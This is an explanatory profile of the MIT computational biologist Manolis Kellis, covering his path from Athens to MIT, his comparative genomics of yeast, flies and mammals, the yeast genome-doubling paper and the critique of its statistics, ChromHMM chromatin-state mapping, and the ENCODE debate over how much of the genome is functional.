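# Manolis Kellis: from comparative genomics at MIT to an MIT professorship

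## How did Manolis Kellis get from Athens to an MIT professorship?

Manolis Kellis, born Manolis Kamvysselis in Athens in 1977, is a professor of computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works in computational biology, which uses algorithms and statistics to study living things. Most of his research is on which parts of the human genome have a function, what they do, and how differences in them lead to disease. He heads the MIT Computational Biology Group and is a member of both MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center whose faculty come from MIT, Harvard and Harvard's hospitals.

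He made his name as a doctoral student by comparing the genomes of four species of yeast. He later took a leading part in ENCODE and Roadmap Epigenomics, two large public projects to catalog the working parts of the human genome. He has recently been building AI tools for drug discovery and for exploring large datasets.

### Three languages

Kellis spent most of his childhood in Athens. When he was 12, the family moved to France, where he and his brother and sister enrolled in a French-speaking school. He told MIT News that he had to work twice as hard there because he translated each math problem into Greek, solved it, and translated the solution back into French. Four years later the family moved to New York, and he started over in English. All three siblings got into MIT in the same year.

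Kellis attributes his interest in evolution to these moves. Greek, French and English share many roots, so a teenager who learns them one after another keeps meeting the same root in altered form. He said he "could trace atoms of inheritance in language", and that his group now traces genes the same way. The parallel is fair, since linguists reconstruct a lost ancestral word by comparing its living descendants, and biologists do much the same with DNA. But he drew it long after he had become a biologist, and by the same account he arrived at MIT with no plans to study biology. The languages probably explain why the subject appealed to him once he encountered it, which happened mostly by luck.

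Kellis went by Kamvysselis as a student and later shortened the name. His doctoral thesis carries both versions, and his MIT page, *Manolis Kellis (Kamvysselis)*, still gives the longer one in brackets. Anyone looking for his earliest papers has to search under the old name.

### Computer science first

Kellis took a bachelor's and a master's degree at MIT in 1999 and a PhD in 2003, all in computer science. As an undergraduate he worked on robotics, image recognition and the analysis of human motion. His master's thesis, "Imagina", was about searching a collection of pictures by drawing: the user sketches a rough shape and the program looks for images that resemble it. A sketch and a photograph of the same object have hardly any pixels in common, so a program of this kind has to reduce both to something simpler, such as outlines, before it can compare them. The full title, which MIT ILP's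 *Prof. Manolis Kellis (Kamvysselis)* preserves, calls this step "cognitive abstraction". (ILP is the Industrial Liaison Program, MIT's office for dealing with companies.)

He also did research at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where *Manolis Kellis*, a profile from the MIT alumni club of Northern California (MITCNC), lists him as a research intern. One project from these years, on surface reconstruction, appeared at Siggraph, the main computer graphics conference, in 1998. In surface reconstruction, a scanner measures a few thousand points on an object, and a program has to work out the surface on which they lie. The project's method, called Crust, first divides space into a Voronoi diagram, which has one cell for each point, containing every location nearer to that point than to any other. It then uses the cells' shapes to determine which points to join. Kellis also wrote programs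 that smoothly turned one 3D model or curve into another, and one that recognized written characters by how their lines bend.

Much of this work, though not biology, involves deciding which parts of two things correspond when the two do not quite match. Comparing genomes starts with the same problem.

### A file full of letters

In his first year as a graduate student, probably around 1999 or 2000, Kellis ran into a friend at MIT's student center, also a computer scientist, who was reading a book on genetics. The friend took him to his lab and showed him an algorithm he was developing to assemble the human genome. Sequencing machines read DNA only in short fragments, and an assembly program uses the overlaps between fragments to put them in order. When Kellis asked to see the data, the friend opened a file with page after page of the letters A, C, G and T. Kellis found it "like reading the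 zeros and ones of my hard drive". He says he devoted himself to the subject overnight.

The friend then introduced him to Eric Lander, according to MIT News' February 2008 profile *On the front lines of the genomic revolution*. Lander, a leader of the Human Genome Project and later the founding director of the Broad Institute, became his thesis adviser together with the MIT professor Bonnie Berger. Lander proposed that Kellis compare the entire genomes of four yeast species. He later said he had "neglected to mention that nobody had ever done anything as ambitious," least of all a graduate student.

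Kellis tells the story much the same way. Bourzac (2006) reports in *Manolis Kellis*, a short Technology Review profile, that Kellis began the PhD knowing little biology and was glad no one had told him that people thought the project impossible. Adviser and student both have reason to enjoy this story, and it has surely gained some polish. Still, it is plausible that a strong programmer with almost no biology was given a very large problem at one of the few places then producing the data to solve it.

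### What there is to find in a genome

A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about three billion of them. A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making a protein or, sometimes, a working molecule of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. The Broad Institute's *Five Questions for Manolis Kellis*, an interview from December 2010, gives a count of roughly 23,000 human genes and compares the genome to a desert with a few oases.

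Some of the DNA outside genes consists of regulatory elements, stretches that affect when, where and how strongly a gene is active. A liver cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes, and they differ largely because regulatory elements switch on different genes in each. Many of these elements work through regulatory motifs, short DNA patterns that particular proteins attach to. In yeast, a motif is typically 6 to 8 letters long.

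Motifs this short are very hard to find by looking at one genome. DNA has four letters, so there are 4,096 possible six-letter words, and each appears about once every 4,096 letters in a random sequence. In three billion letters, each would appear some 700,000 times, and nearly all of those appearances would be meaningless. Genes are easier to find because they are longer and begin and end with recognizable signals, but some stretches of DNA look like genes by chance.

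Comparative genomics gets around this by using evolution as a filter. Two related species inherit their DNA from a common ancestor, and each collects random copying errors after they split. Errors accumulate in DNA that has no function because they do no harm there. An error in functional DNA often harms the animal or yeast cell that carries it, which then leaves fewer descendants, so the error tends to disappear. After millions of years, the functional parts stand out because they have changed less than the DNA around them.

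Suppose, for example, that a letter with no function has a 60 percent chance of being the same in two species. All eight letters of a useless stretch would then match less than 2 percent of the time. A whole genome would still contain many chance matches, so adding a third and a fourth species helps a lot, because a useless stretch would have to match by chance in all of them. The choice of species also matters, because almost everything matches in very close relatives, useful or not, and the sequences of very distant ones are hard to line up at all.

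Preservation shows that a stretch of DNA matters, but not what it does. To work out its function, Kellis looks at how it has changed. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet stands for one building block of the protein. If a single letter drops out, every later triplet shifts and the rest of the protein is garbled. If three letters drop out together, the protein may lose just one building block and still work. The gaps that survive in real genes therefore tend to be multiples of three letters long, while gaps elsewhere can be any length. Kellis calls such a telltale pattern an evolutionary signature, and other kinds of functional element have their own signatures.

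DNA that differs between species may be useless, or it may do something that only one of the species needs, so differences are weaker evidence about function than similarities are.

### Appointments

After his PhD, Kellis spent about a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and Harvard, according to *Mendel Lectures 2002—2022* (Krejčí, Hobzová and colleagues, 2022). The alumni club's profile also lists a postdoctoral post at the Broad. In 2004, five years after his bachelor's degree, he joined the MIT faculty, CSAIL and the Broad.

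MIT gives some junior professors a career development chair, a named post that lasts a few years. Kellis held the Class of 1964 chair in September 2006 and the Karl Van Tassel chair by February 2008. He was an associate professor by December 2010 and received tenure, a permanent appointment, in 2011. He later became a full professor, and had that title by March 2021, when he spoke at an MIT conference on health.

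His rank at the Broad is less clear, because MIT's pages use two titles. On the Broad Institute's *Broadies* page, institute members are the faculty who set its scientific direction. Associate members are affiliates who can lead projects there, and MIT counts more than 350 of them. The Broad introduced Kellis as an associate member in its 2010 interview. The program for the March 2021 conference lists him as an institute member and another speaker on the same panel as an associate member, so it distinguishes between the two ranks. He was probably promoted between the interview and the conference. However, the MIT Computational Biology Group's *People* page still lists him as an associate member, and it is recent enough to include a 2022 PhD among the alumni. His title on that page may be out of date.

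### The group and the courses

That page also lists about twenty postdoctoral researchers, six PhD students and more than forty undergraduates, with projects that range from ancient human DNA to protein models for drug design. Most members are computer scientists. The group has had its own experimental biologists, but it has relied heavily on partners at the Broad, Harvard Medical School and elsewhere for experiments. Krejčí and colleagues credit Kellis with more than 20 multi-year grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and report that former trainees now hold faculty posts at universities including Stanford, Harvard and UCLA.

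Kellis taught MIT's undergraduate algorithms courses for several years with Ron Rivest, Erik Demaine and others. His own course, "Computational Biology: Genomes, Networks, Evolution", is for advanced undergraduates and new graduate students. The fall 2018 lectures are free on YouTube, and the topics listed on Class Central's *MIT Computational Biology* page include deep learning, population genetics, cancer genomics and genome engineering. He has also won MIT's Ruth and Joel Spira teaching award.

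### Honors

| Year | Honor | Giver | Work honored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1999 and 2003 | First Paris Kanellakis graduate fellowship | MIT | Support for doctoral study |
| For a 2003 thesis | Sprowls Award | MIT | Best doctoral thesis in computer science |
| 2006 | TR35 | Technology Review | Algorithms for analyzing whole genomes of different species |
| 2007 | CAREER award | National Science Foundation | Plan for comparing mammalian genomes, with new courses |
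| 2008 | Sloan Research Fellowship | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation | Early independent research |
| 2010 | Presidential Early Career Award (PECASE) | US president, on NIH's nomination | Methods for comparing genomes and combining large datasets |
| 2011 | Niki Award | Athens Information Technology | Research on the human genome |
| 2019 | Mendel Medal | Mendel Lectures, Brno | Lecture on the genetic circuitry of disease |
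| By 2022 | Director's Transformative Research Award | NIH | Research grant |

Most of these honors recognize promise. TR35 is Technology Review's yearly list of 35 innovators under 35. The editors choose them with a panel of outside judges, according to MIT News' *MIT faculty, alumni cited as top young innovators in Technology Review*. MIT owns the magazine, and three MIT faculty members were on the list that year. The Sloan fellowships go to early-career researchers, whom senior scientists judge on their record and their potential to lead a field.

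The PECASE is the highest honor the US government gives scientists and engineers early in their careers. Ten federal departments and agencies nominate candidates for innovative research and community service, such as public education. Kellis was one of 85 recipients, according to NHGRI, the genome institute within NIH, and met President Obama at the White House on December 13, 2010.

The CAREER award is a grant that includes a teaching plan. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists Kellis's award at $1,067,309 over six years from December 2007. He proposed to find matching genes across dozens of mammals, to recognize genes by their evolutionary signatures, and to find motifs even where evolution had moved or deleted some copies. He also promised new courses and a textbook.

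The Mendel Medal goes to the speakers in a lecture series at the abbey in Brno where Gregor Mendel experimented on peas, so it recognizes an invitation to speak more than a win over other candidates. Emmanuelle Charpentier, who shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry the following year, spoke in the same season. The Transformative Research Award is a grant that NIH set up in 2009 for proposals that could create or overturn a paradigm, according to Caltech's *BBE Researchers Receive NIH Award for Transformative Research*, so reviewers judged a plan rather than a result.

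### Publications and citations

Krejčí and colleagues credited Kellis with more than 245 journal publications and 130,000 citations in 2022. Google Scholar listed about 190,000 citations in April 2025, and according to MIT CSAIL's undated profile, *Manolis Kellis*, he now has over 325 publications and 200,000 citations. Databases differ in what they count, so these figures are not strictly comparable over time. Exaly's stricter tally, *Manolis Kellis* (2024), listed 259 papers and 131,673 citations in February of that year, with an h-index of 116, meaning 116 papers had at least 116 citations each.

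In Exaly's breakdown of Kellis's citations, the ENCODE project's main 2012 paper accounts for 15,516, and the top five papers together account for 36,860, or 28 percent of the total. All five came from large consortia, some with hundreds of authors. The total is therefore a fair sign of how widely other scientists use the projects Kellis worked on, but a poor measure of his own share in them.

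## What did his doctoral work on yeast genomes find, and has it held up?

An international consortium published the DNA sequence of baker's yeast in 1996, but years later biologists still disagreed about how many genes it contained. Estimates ranged from 4,800 to 6,400.

The difficulty was with open reading frames (ORFs), stretches of DNA with a start signal and no stop signal until the end. Protein-coding genes have this form, but so does a lot of meaningless DNA. Three of the 64 possible triplets mean "stop", so a random sequence has one about every 21 triplets. The chance of 100 triplets without a stop is a little under 1 percent, but a genome of 12 million letters has so many possible starting points that this happens often. A short ORF could therefore be an accident, while one of several hundred triplets is almost certainly a gene.

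The public catalog listed 6,062 open reading frames (ORFs) of at least 100 triplets. Biologists had named 3,966 of them and described each in at least one publication. Little besides length suggested that the other 2,096 were genes. In his thesis, *Computational Comparative Genomics* (submitted under his original name, Kamvysselis, in 2003), Kellis compared baker's yeast with three close relatives, *Saccharomyces paradoxus*, *S. mikatae* and *S. bayanus*, to try to distinguish real genes from ORFs that occur by chance. A sequencing center run by MIT and the Whitehead Institute read each letter of the three new genomes about seven times on average and recovered roughly 95 percent of each. Kellis, Lander and three colleagues published the main results in *Nature* in 2003, and a fuller account of the methods followed in 2004.

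### Matching the genes

Kellis first had to find each gene's ortholog, the gene in another species that descends from the same gene in the common ancestor. This is difficult in yeast, which has hundreds of pairs of old duplicate genes, so a gene in one species may resemble two or more in another. A common method paired genes that were each other's best match, so if a gene had recently duplicated, the method found only one of the copies.

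Kellis instead linked any two genes with similar proteins, then removed links in stages. For each gene, he first dropped every link less than 80 percent as strong as that gene's strongest. Next he used synteny, the preserved order of genes along the chromosomes. Where at least three neighboring genes had clear partners that were also neighbors in the other species, he preferred matches within that stretch to matches elsewhere. This distinguished nearly identical duplicates in different places.

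For the links that remained, he looked for "best unambiguous subsets". In such a group, every member's best match is inside the group, and no outsider's best match is. *Genome Correspondence*, the first chapter of the thesis, has a small example with genes A, B and C in one species, genes 1, 2 and 3 in another, and these similarity scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80 | 35 | 40 |
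| **2** | 60 | 30 | 35 |
| **3** | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Gene A's best match is gene 1, and A is the best match for both 1 and 2. C and 3 are each other's best match, and B's best match is also 3. The genes so fall into two groups, A-1-2 and B-C-3, and the program can delete every link between them. A program that accepted only mutual best matches would have paired A with 1 and C with 3 and left 2 and B unmatched, although 2 may well be a recent copy of 1.

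With all the stages together, Kellis found a single clear partner in each relative for more than 90 percent of baker's yeast genes.

### Counting the gaps

After lining up the genes, Kellis compared how DNA had changed within and between them. Letters differed in at least one relative at 58 percent of positions between genes and 30 percent within them, only a twofold difference. Gaps in the alignment distinguished genes from the DNA between them much better. Gaps whose length is not a multiple of three, which would garble a protein if they fell within a gene, filled 10.2 percent of the aligned positions between genes but only 0.14 percent of those within genes, a ratio of about 75 to 1.

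Kellis turned this into a score he called reading frame conservation. A program numbers the letters of the baker's yeast ORF 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on, does the same for the relative's sequence, and calculates the share of aligned letters whose numbers agree. It works in overlapping windows of 100 letters, tries all three possible starting numbers in each window, keeps the best result, and averages the windows.

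Each relative then added one point to an ORF's total if its score was above a cutoff and subtracted one if its score was below. The cutoff was 80 percent for *S. paradoxus*, the closest relative, 75 percent for *S. mikatae* and 70 percent for *S. bayanus*. A relative with no usable sequence at that spot did not count. Kellis kept ORFs with a total of 1 or more, rejected those with −1 or less, and inspected the rest by eye.

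In an invented example, *S. paradoxus* has lost letter 125 of a 300-letter ORF, which is scored in five windows. Three windows do not include the gap and score 100 percent. The other two score about 75 percent, because the program picks the starting number that fits the longer side of the gap. The average is about 90 percent, so *S. paradoxus* adds a point, even though the missing letter would garble more than half of the protein. If the other two relatives have more gaps and score 60 and 50 percent, each subtracts a point, so the total is −1 and Kellis rejects the ORF. Without the *S. bayanus* sequence, the total would be 0 and he would have to decide for himself. One very close relative is not enough, and in the real data *S. paradoxus* had often had too little time to accumulate gaps.

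Kellis tried the test on sequences whose status he thought he knew. It rejected only 15 of the 3,966 named genes but about 96 percent of 340 control sequences from between genes. Most of the controls that passed seemed, on inspection, to contain real coding sequence. He then removed about 500 ORFs from the catalog: 366 because of the test, 105 after inspection, and 32 because they were parts of neighboring genes. He also added 43 short genes and corrected the boundaries of hundreds of others. The changes affected about 15 percent of yeast genes.

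The error rates probably make the test look slightly more accurate than it is. Most of the ORFs Kamvysselis rejected were short, and the test may not work as well on short, obscure ORFs as it did on well-studied genes. He also judged that all 15 rejected named genes were probably spurious, so he counted the test's apparent mistakes as successes.

The laboratory checks are more convincing. Where an alignment jumped from one well-preserved reading frame to another, Kellis suspected an error in the published sequence, and resequencing confirmed 32 such errors. He also predicted 58 new introns, stretches that a cell cuts out of a gene's RNA before making the protein. Another group had independently found 20 of them by experiment. Also in 2003, Cliften and colleagues compared six yeast species, and they too revised the gene catalog and searched for regulatory motifs, so the general approach did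 not depend on one team's programs. Kellis later extended it to flies and mammals.

### Motifs from conservation alone

Regulatory motifs have no start or stop signals and are too short to stand out in a single genome. Kellis began with a motif that biologists already understood, the binding site of Gal4, a protein that controls genes for using the sugar galactose. The site consists of CGG, then any 11 letters, then CCG. Between genes, 12.5 percent of the places with this pattern were the same in all four species, compared with 2.4 percent for random patterns of the same kind. Within genes, the figure for the Gal4 pattern was only 3 percent, although DNA there generally changes less. A pattern that evolution preserves between genes but not within them is probably a motif, and one can look for such patterns without knowing what they do.

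Kellis examined all 45,760 patterns of two triplets separated by 0 to 21 unspecified letters. He looked for those preserved unusually often between genes, more often between genes than within them, or at different rates before and after genes. About 2,400 met at least one of these conditions. He extended them with neighboring letters that also tended to be preserved, then merged those that overlapped or occurred in the same places, which left 72 motifs.

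In the thesis's overview, he writes that the 72 motifs include "virtually all previously known regulatory motifs", but in his detailed comparison they cover 36 of the 55 known motifs he had collected, or 28 of the 33 that were strongly preserved. That is still a very good result for a search that used no knowledge of what any gene does. Forty-two of the 72 had no match on his list. He could link some of these to genes with a shared role, but many had no known function, so they were candidates for experiments.

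### What became of the rejected genes

The Saccharomyces Genome Database, the public catalog Kellis had set out to correct, now uses the label "dubious" for ORFs that probably do not encode a functional protein. The label separates them from verified and uncharacterized genes without deleting them. This was sensible, because later work has made it harder to call an ORF "not real", as Kellis did in his thesis.

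In 2023 Wacholder, Carvunis and colleagues examined which parts of yeast RNA are read by ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines. They found almost 19,000 translated stretches outside the standard catalog. Only 14 showed detectable signs that natural selection was preserving their sequence. But when the team studied a sample of the others, they found that some play a part in processes such as DNA repair and the response to stress.

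An ORF that fails Kellis's test may therefore still encode something useful, perhaps only to baker's yeast. In his thesis, one rejected ORF, YBR184W, looked like a real gene that was changing too fast to pass. Kellis also found that the test was unreliable for ORFs of fewer than 50 triplets, and many of the newly found stretches are very short. His revision has held up well as a list of conserved genes, but it does not include everything yeast translates.

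### A doubled genome

His next big paper was about the old duplicates that had complicated the matching. In 1997 Ken Wolfe and Denis Shields had proposed that an ancestor of baker's yeast doubled its entire genome. Their evidence was that some pairs of regions on different chromosomes contained a few similar genes in the same order. Critics replied that these genes made up only about 8 percent of yeast genes, that the paired regions covered less than half of the genome, and that many separate local duplications could have produced the same pattern.

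In *Proof and evolutionary analysis of ancient genome duplication in the yeast Saccharomyces* (2004), Kellis, Birren and Lander tested the idea by sequencing *Kluyveromyces waltii*, a yeast whose ancestors split off before the supposed doubling.

After a genome doubles, most of the spare genes disappear, some from one copy of a region and some from the other. Suppose *K. waltii* has genes 1 to 10 in a row. One region of baker's yeast might keep genes 1, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and its sister region 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The two regions share only gene 3, so they look almost unrelated. But comparing both with *K. waltii* shows that their genes interleave and together account for all ten.

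Kellis and colleagues found this pattern almost everywhere. They identified 253 blocks of *K. waltii* that each matched two regions of baker's yeast, and merged them into 145 pairs of sister regions covering 88 percent of the baker's yeast genome. In 47 of the blocks, no gene survived in both copies, so nobody could have recognized the pairing from baker's yeast alone. The centromeres, the points by which a dividing cell pulls its chromosomes apart, also fit the pattern. Each of the eight in *K. waltii* matched exactly two of the 16 in baker's yeast.

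Some biologists kept arguing for a series of smaller duplications, but the centromeres are hard to explain that way. Three months later another team published four more yeast genomes. These also seemed to confirm the doubling, according to Genome Biology's *How yeasts evolve* (2004).

Kellis and his coauthors left open whether one yeast had doubled its own genome or two close relatives had fused. Keener reports in *Yeast Genome Doubling* that a later analysis points to a hybrid of two species. If so, the two copies of each gene already differed when the genomes combined, and some changes that seemed to follow the doubling may have happened before it.

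### The 95 percent

The most disputed part of the paper is about what happened to the spare genes that survived. In 1970 the geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed that after a duplication one copy keeps the old function, leaving the other free to change and perhaps take on a new one. Others thought both copies would change faster.

The yeast genome still has 457 gene pairs from the doubling. In 76 of them, at least one copy's protein had changed at least 50 percent faster than its counterpart in *K. waltii*. In 72 of those 76 (95 percent), only one copy had changed that much faster. Kellis and colleagues called this strong support for Ohno's model.

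Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at Caltech who had also done his doctorate under Bonnie Berger at MIT, challenged the claim in a blog post, where he offered a "p-value prize". A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Kellis and his coauthors gave p-values for other findings, such as the large number of protein kinases among the fast pairs, but not for the 95 percent figure.

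Fast copies were so rare that chance alone would seldom put two in the same pair. The 457 pairs contain 914 copies, of which 80 (8.75 percent) were fast: one in each of 72 pairs and two in each of four others. If fast copies fell at random, about 3.5 pairs would have two (457 × 0.0875²) and about 73 would have one. Of the pairs with a fast copy, 95 percent would then have only one, which is the figure the paper calls striking.

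Even a count of zero pairs with two fast copies would have given Ohno only weak support, because chance alone would produce that result about 3 percent of the time.

A reasonable defense is that Ohno's critics predicted that both copies would usually speed up together, not a random scatter. In that case, most of the 76 pairs should have had two fast copies. The method is even slightly biased toward finding two fast copies, because it compares both with the same *K. waltii* gene, and if that gene evolved unusually slowly, both look fast. The result therefore counts against the critics' prediction, but it does not show that one copy frees the other to change by staying the same, which is the central claim of Ohno's model.

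The same paper has better evidence from 115 gene pairs in which one copy had changed at least 50 percent faster than the other. Deleting the slower copy killed the yeast in about 21 of these pairs (18 percent), while deleting the faster copy never did. If either copy were equally likely to be the essential one, the chance of this result would be about one in two million. The two copies clearly differ in importance, but genes that a cell can do without tend to change faster anyway, so the faster copy may have lost part of its old function without gaining a new one.

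The paper's best-known example is open to the same doubt. Kellis and his co-authors infer that Sir3, a protein that silences genes, evolved a new function after splitting from Orc1, which helps to start DNA copying. But Orc1 belongs to a group of proteins that also takes part in silencing, so the ancestor may have done both jobs.

Work on other duplicates suggests that uneven change is common but far from universal. Conant and Wagner, in *Asymmetric Sequence Divergence of Duplicate Genes*, found it in 20 to 30 percent of duplicate pairs across four genomes, similar to the 25 percent (115 of 457) of pairs in yeast. *A direct experimental test of Ohno’s hypothesis* compares laboratory populations evolving with one or two copies of a gene. Those with two became more varied and accumulated key combinations of helpful mutations sooner, but their traits did not evolve faster, possibly because harmful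 mutations soon disabled one of the copies. Harmful mutations may also have disabled most of the spare genes in yeast, about 88 percent of which have disappeared since the doubling.

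## What did Kellis and his group contribute to ENCODE and the Roadmap Epigenomics project?

After yeast, Kellis turned to animals, whose genomes are larger and have far more DNA outside genes. In 2007 he and a consortium of fly researchers compared the genomes of 12 fruit fly species, and in 2011 he helped lead a comparison of 29 mammal genomes. Both projects relied on evolutionary signatures.

### Three signatures

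Kellis's test for protein-coding genes in yeast used gaps. With the genomes of 12 flies, he could also use changes to single letters. Different triplets of letters often stand for the same building block of a protein. GAA and GAG, for example, both mean glutamic acid, so a change from one to the other doesn't alter the protein. Such changes are much more common in protein-coding genes than one would expect by chance.

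RNA structures change differently. Some RNA molecules work by folding back on themselves, with A pairing with U (RNA's version of T) and C with G. A change on one side of a pair weakens the fold, but a matching change on the other side repairs it, so one species may have G and C where another has A and U. In a fold of 26 pairs in one fly gene, the team counted 16 such repairs.

Kellis looked for regulatory motifs as he had in yeast, by searching for patterns that evolution preserves unusually often. The program scored each copy of a motif by adding up the lengths of the branches of the flies' family tree on which the copy seemed to have survived, so a copy that one species had lost could still score well.

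The gene test accepted 97 percent of the 4,711 fly genes that had descriptive names and rejected 99 percent of 15,000 random stretches of DNA outside genes. It also rejected 414 of the 9,022 genes without such names. Curators of FlyBase, the public catalog of fly genes, reviewed those 414 and deleted or reclassified 222, marked 73 as doubtful and left 119 unchanged. The curators took part in the study, so their review was not independent, but it was stricter than Kellis's own review of his yeast results.

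Sequencing short RNAs from flies provided a better check on the search for microRNAs, which are short RNAs that reduce gene activity. It confirmed 84 of the program's 101 predictions, including 24 of the 41 new ones. It also found another 50 microRNAs that the program had missed, often because fewer species shared them or they had unusual shapes. In *Scientists compare 12 fruit fly genomes* (2007), Kellis said the comparison had revealed "things we never thought were possible using one genome sequence alone".

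### How much of the human genome is under constraint?

Earlier comparisons of humans with mice, rats and dogs had suggested that evolution preserves at least 5 percent of the human genome, but they could locate only a small part of that 5 percent. With four species, a letter that has no function still has about a 50 percent chance of being the same in all of them, and a stretch of 12 such letters has about one chance in a thousand of matching. In a genome of three billion letters, that means about three million false matches. With 29 mammals, the chance that a 12-letter stretch with no function matches in all of them falls below one in 10²⁵.

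In *A high-resolution map of human evolutionary constraint using 29 mammals*, Lindblad-Toh, Garber and colleagues estimated that at least 5.5 percent of the human genome is under constraint, close to the earlier estimate. Their advance was to locate 3.6 million constrained pieces, which average 36 letters in length and together cover 4.2 percent of the genome. More than two thirds of these pieces lie between genes or in introns. Using evolutionary signatures and laboratory data, the team suggested functions for about 60 percent of the constrained letters.

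The 5.5 percent was a minimum. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* draws on a later comparison of 240 mammals, which puts about 13 percent of the human genome under some degree of constraint. Only about 3.5 percent meets the comparison's cutoff for strong evidence at the level of single DNA letters.

Comparing species seldom shows where an element is active, because evolution preserves an enhancer in the same way whether it works in the liver or the brain. Kellis needed measurements from cells to determine where elements were active.

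### Chromatin states

Cells wind their DNA around proteins called histones and attach chemical marks to these proteins. Histone marks are part of the epigenome, the set of chemical marks that affect which genes a cell uses. A histone mark's name describes the chemical change and its location. For example, H3K4me3 is three methyl groups (me3) on the fourth building block, a lysine (K), of histone H3. The Roadmap project measured five histone marks in every sample.

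| Mark | Where it usually occurs |
|---|---|
| H3K4me3 | Promoters, where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA |
| H3K4me1 | Enhancers |
| H3K36me3 | Genes that the cell is copying |
| H3K27me3 | Genes that a group of proteins called Polycomb keeps off |
| H3K9me3 | Tightly packed, mostly silent DNA |

Kellis's group looked for chromatin states, combinations of marks that recur across the genome. No single mark is a reliable label, and five tracks of data along three billion letters are too much to read by eye. Jason Ernst, a postdoctoral researcher in the group from 2008 to 2011 and later a professor at UCLA, led development of the algorithms for finding these states, including the program ChromHMM.

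Roadmap Epigenomics' *Chromatin state learning* describes the procedure. To measure a mark, a laboratory uses an antibody to pull out the pieces of DNA that carry it and sequences them. ChromHMM divides the genome into bins of 200 letters and counts the pieces from each bin. It records the mark as present in a bin if the count exceeds that of a control sample by so much that chance would produce it less than once in 10,000 times, and as absent otherwise. Each bin then has five yes-or-no values, one for each mark.

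The program then fits a hidden Markov model. In this model, each bin has a state that can't be observed directly, which determines how likely each mark is to appear and affects the probable state of the next bin. The program starts with rough guesses for all these probabilities and, without a predefined description of an enhancer, adjusts them repeatedly until they fit the data well.

Neighboring bins help the program classify a bin when a measurement fails. In an invented example with one mark and two states, 80 percent of enhancer bins and 1 percent of quiet bins show the mark. An enhancer bin has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, and a quiet bin has a 1 percent chance of being followed by an enhancer. If a bin without the mark lies between two enhancer bins, the probability that it is an enhancer with a missing signal is proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.128. The corresponding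 figure for a quiet bin is 0.2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.002. The program therefore calls the bin an enhancer, at odds of about 65 to 1.

Finally, ChromHMM gives each bin its most probable state, and researchers name the states by checking which known features they overlap. For instance, a state that often covers the starts of active genes is named "active promoter". Researchers also choose the number of states. For Roadmap, they tried models with 10 to 25 states and settled on 15 because larger models added few clear distinctions. The labels summarize the marks well, but an "enhancer" on the map is a prediction until someone tests it.

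### ENCODE

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, began in 2003, when NHGRI set out to find all the functional elements in the human genome. According to *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)*, the consortium first compared methods on 1 percent of the genome and expanded to the whole genome in 2007. Its laboratories recorded where cells copy DNA into RNA, where regulatory proteins bind, where the DNA is open enough for proteins to reach, and where different histone marks occur.

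Kellis's group worked mainly on the analysis. Ernst and colleagues mapped chromatin states in nine human cell types in 2011, and other members searched for motifs and compared the mapped regions across species. Another member, Pouya Kheradpour, worked with experimental partners to test motifs in about 2,000 predicted enhancers. The consortium's main paper, *An integrated encyclopedia of DNA elements in the human genome*, published in September 2012, lists Kellis, Ernst and eight others from MIT among its many authors.

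That paper assigned a "biochemical function" to about 80 percent of the genome. MIT's headline at the time, still listed on the MIT Computational Biology Group's *Our research in the news* page, was "Researchers identify biochemical functions for most of the human genome". Many newspapers went further and announced the end of "junk DNA", the old name for DNA that does nothing useful.

### What counts as a function?

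Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Houston, and his colleagues criticized the 80 percent figure in 2013 in *On the immortality of television sets*. They argued that the function of an organ or a stretch of DNA is the effect for which natural selection has kept it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. By this standard, showing that a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, or that a cell copies it into RNA, is not enough to show that the DNA has a function.

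Graur and colleagues also pointed to the gap between ENCODE's figure of 80 percent and the much smaller share of the genome that evolution preserves. They argued that if most functional DNA shows no trace of selection, it must somehow be immune to harmful mutations, which they thought absurd.

Their argument still has support. *Genomic indicators of gene function* assumes that a stretch of DNA is junk until someone demonstrates a function for it, and lists biological noise, leaky copying and experimental error as sources of activity other than function.

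Kellis's own fly data had already suggested that many sites where a protein binds DNA do little if evolution has not preserved the motif there. Sites where the muscle regulator Mef2 bound a preserved motif were about eight times as common near muscle genes as expected by chance. When the motif had not survived in other species, binding sites were at most twice as common as expected.

Kellis and four other senior ENCODE scientists led the consortium's fullest answer, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014). The paper separates three kinds of evidence for function. Genetic evidence comes from changing a piece of DNA and seeing whether the cell or animal changes. It is the most direct kind, but it is slow to gather and can miss effects that are small, appear only in rare cells, or are masked when another element compensates. Evolutionary evidence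 covers all cell types at once but can barely detect elements that only humans have. Biochemical evidence shows the cell type in which an element is active and its likely role, but the activity may have no consequence.

They also broke down the biochemical coverage. These are the shares of the genome with a signal in at least one of the cell types tested:

| Evidence | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
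| Motifs and "footprints" where regulatory proteins seem to touch the DNA, outside protein-coding sequence | 11% |
| Wider regions around bound proteins | About 15% |
| Histone marks of promoters or enhancers | About 20% |
| Histone marks of copying into RNA | About 33% |
| At least one repressive histone mark | Over 50% |
| RNA copies of any kind | Over 75% |

Most of the high total therefore comes from the weakest kinds of evidence. For the type of RNA whose abundance the team could estimate, 70 percent of the coverage came from molecules with less than about one copy per cell. The methods are also coarse. A typical enhancer on a chromatin-state map is about 600 letters long, while the motifs inside it have 6 to 15 letters each. If only five ten-letter motifs in an enhancer are functional, they make up about 8 percent of the marked stretch.

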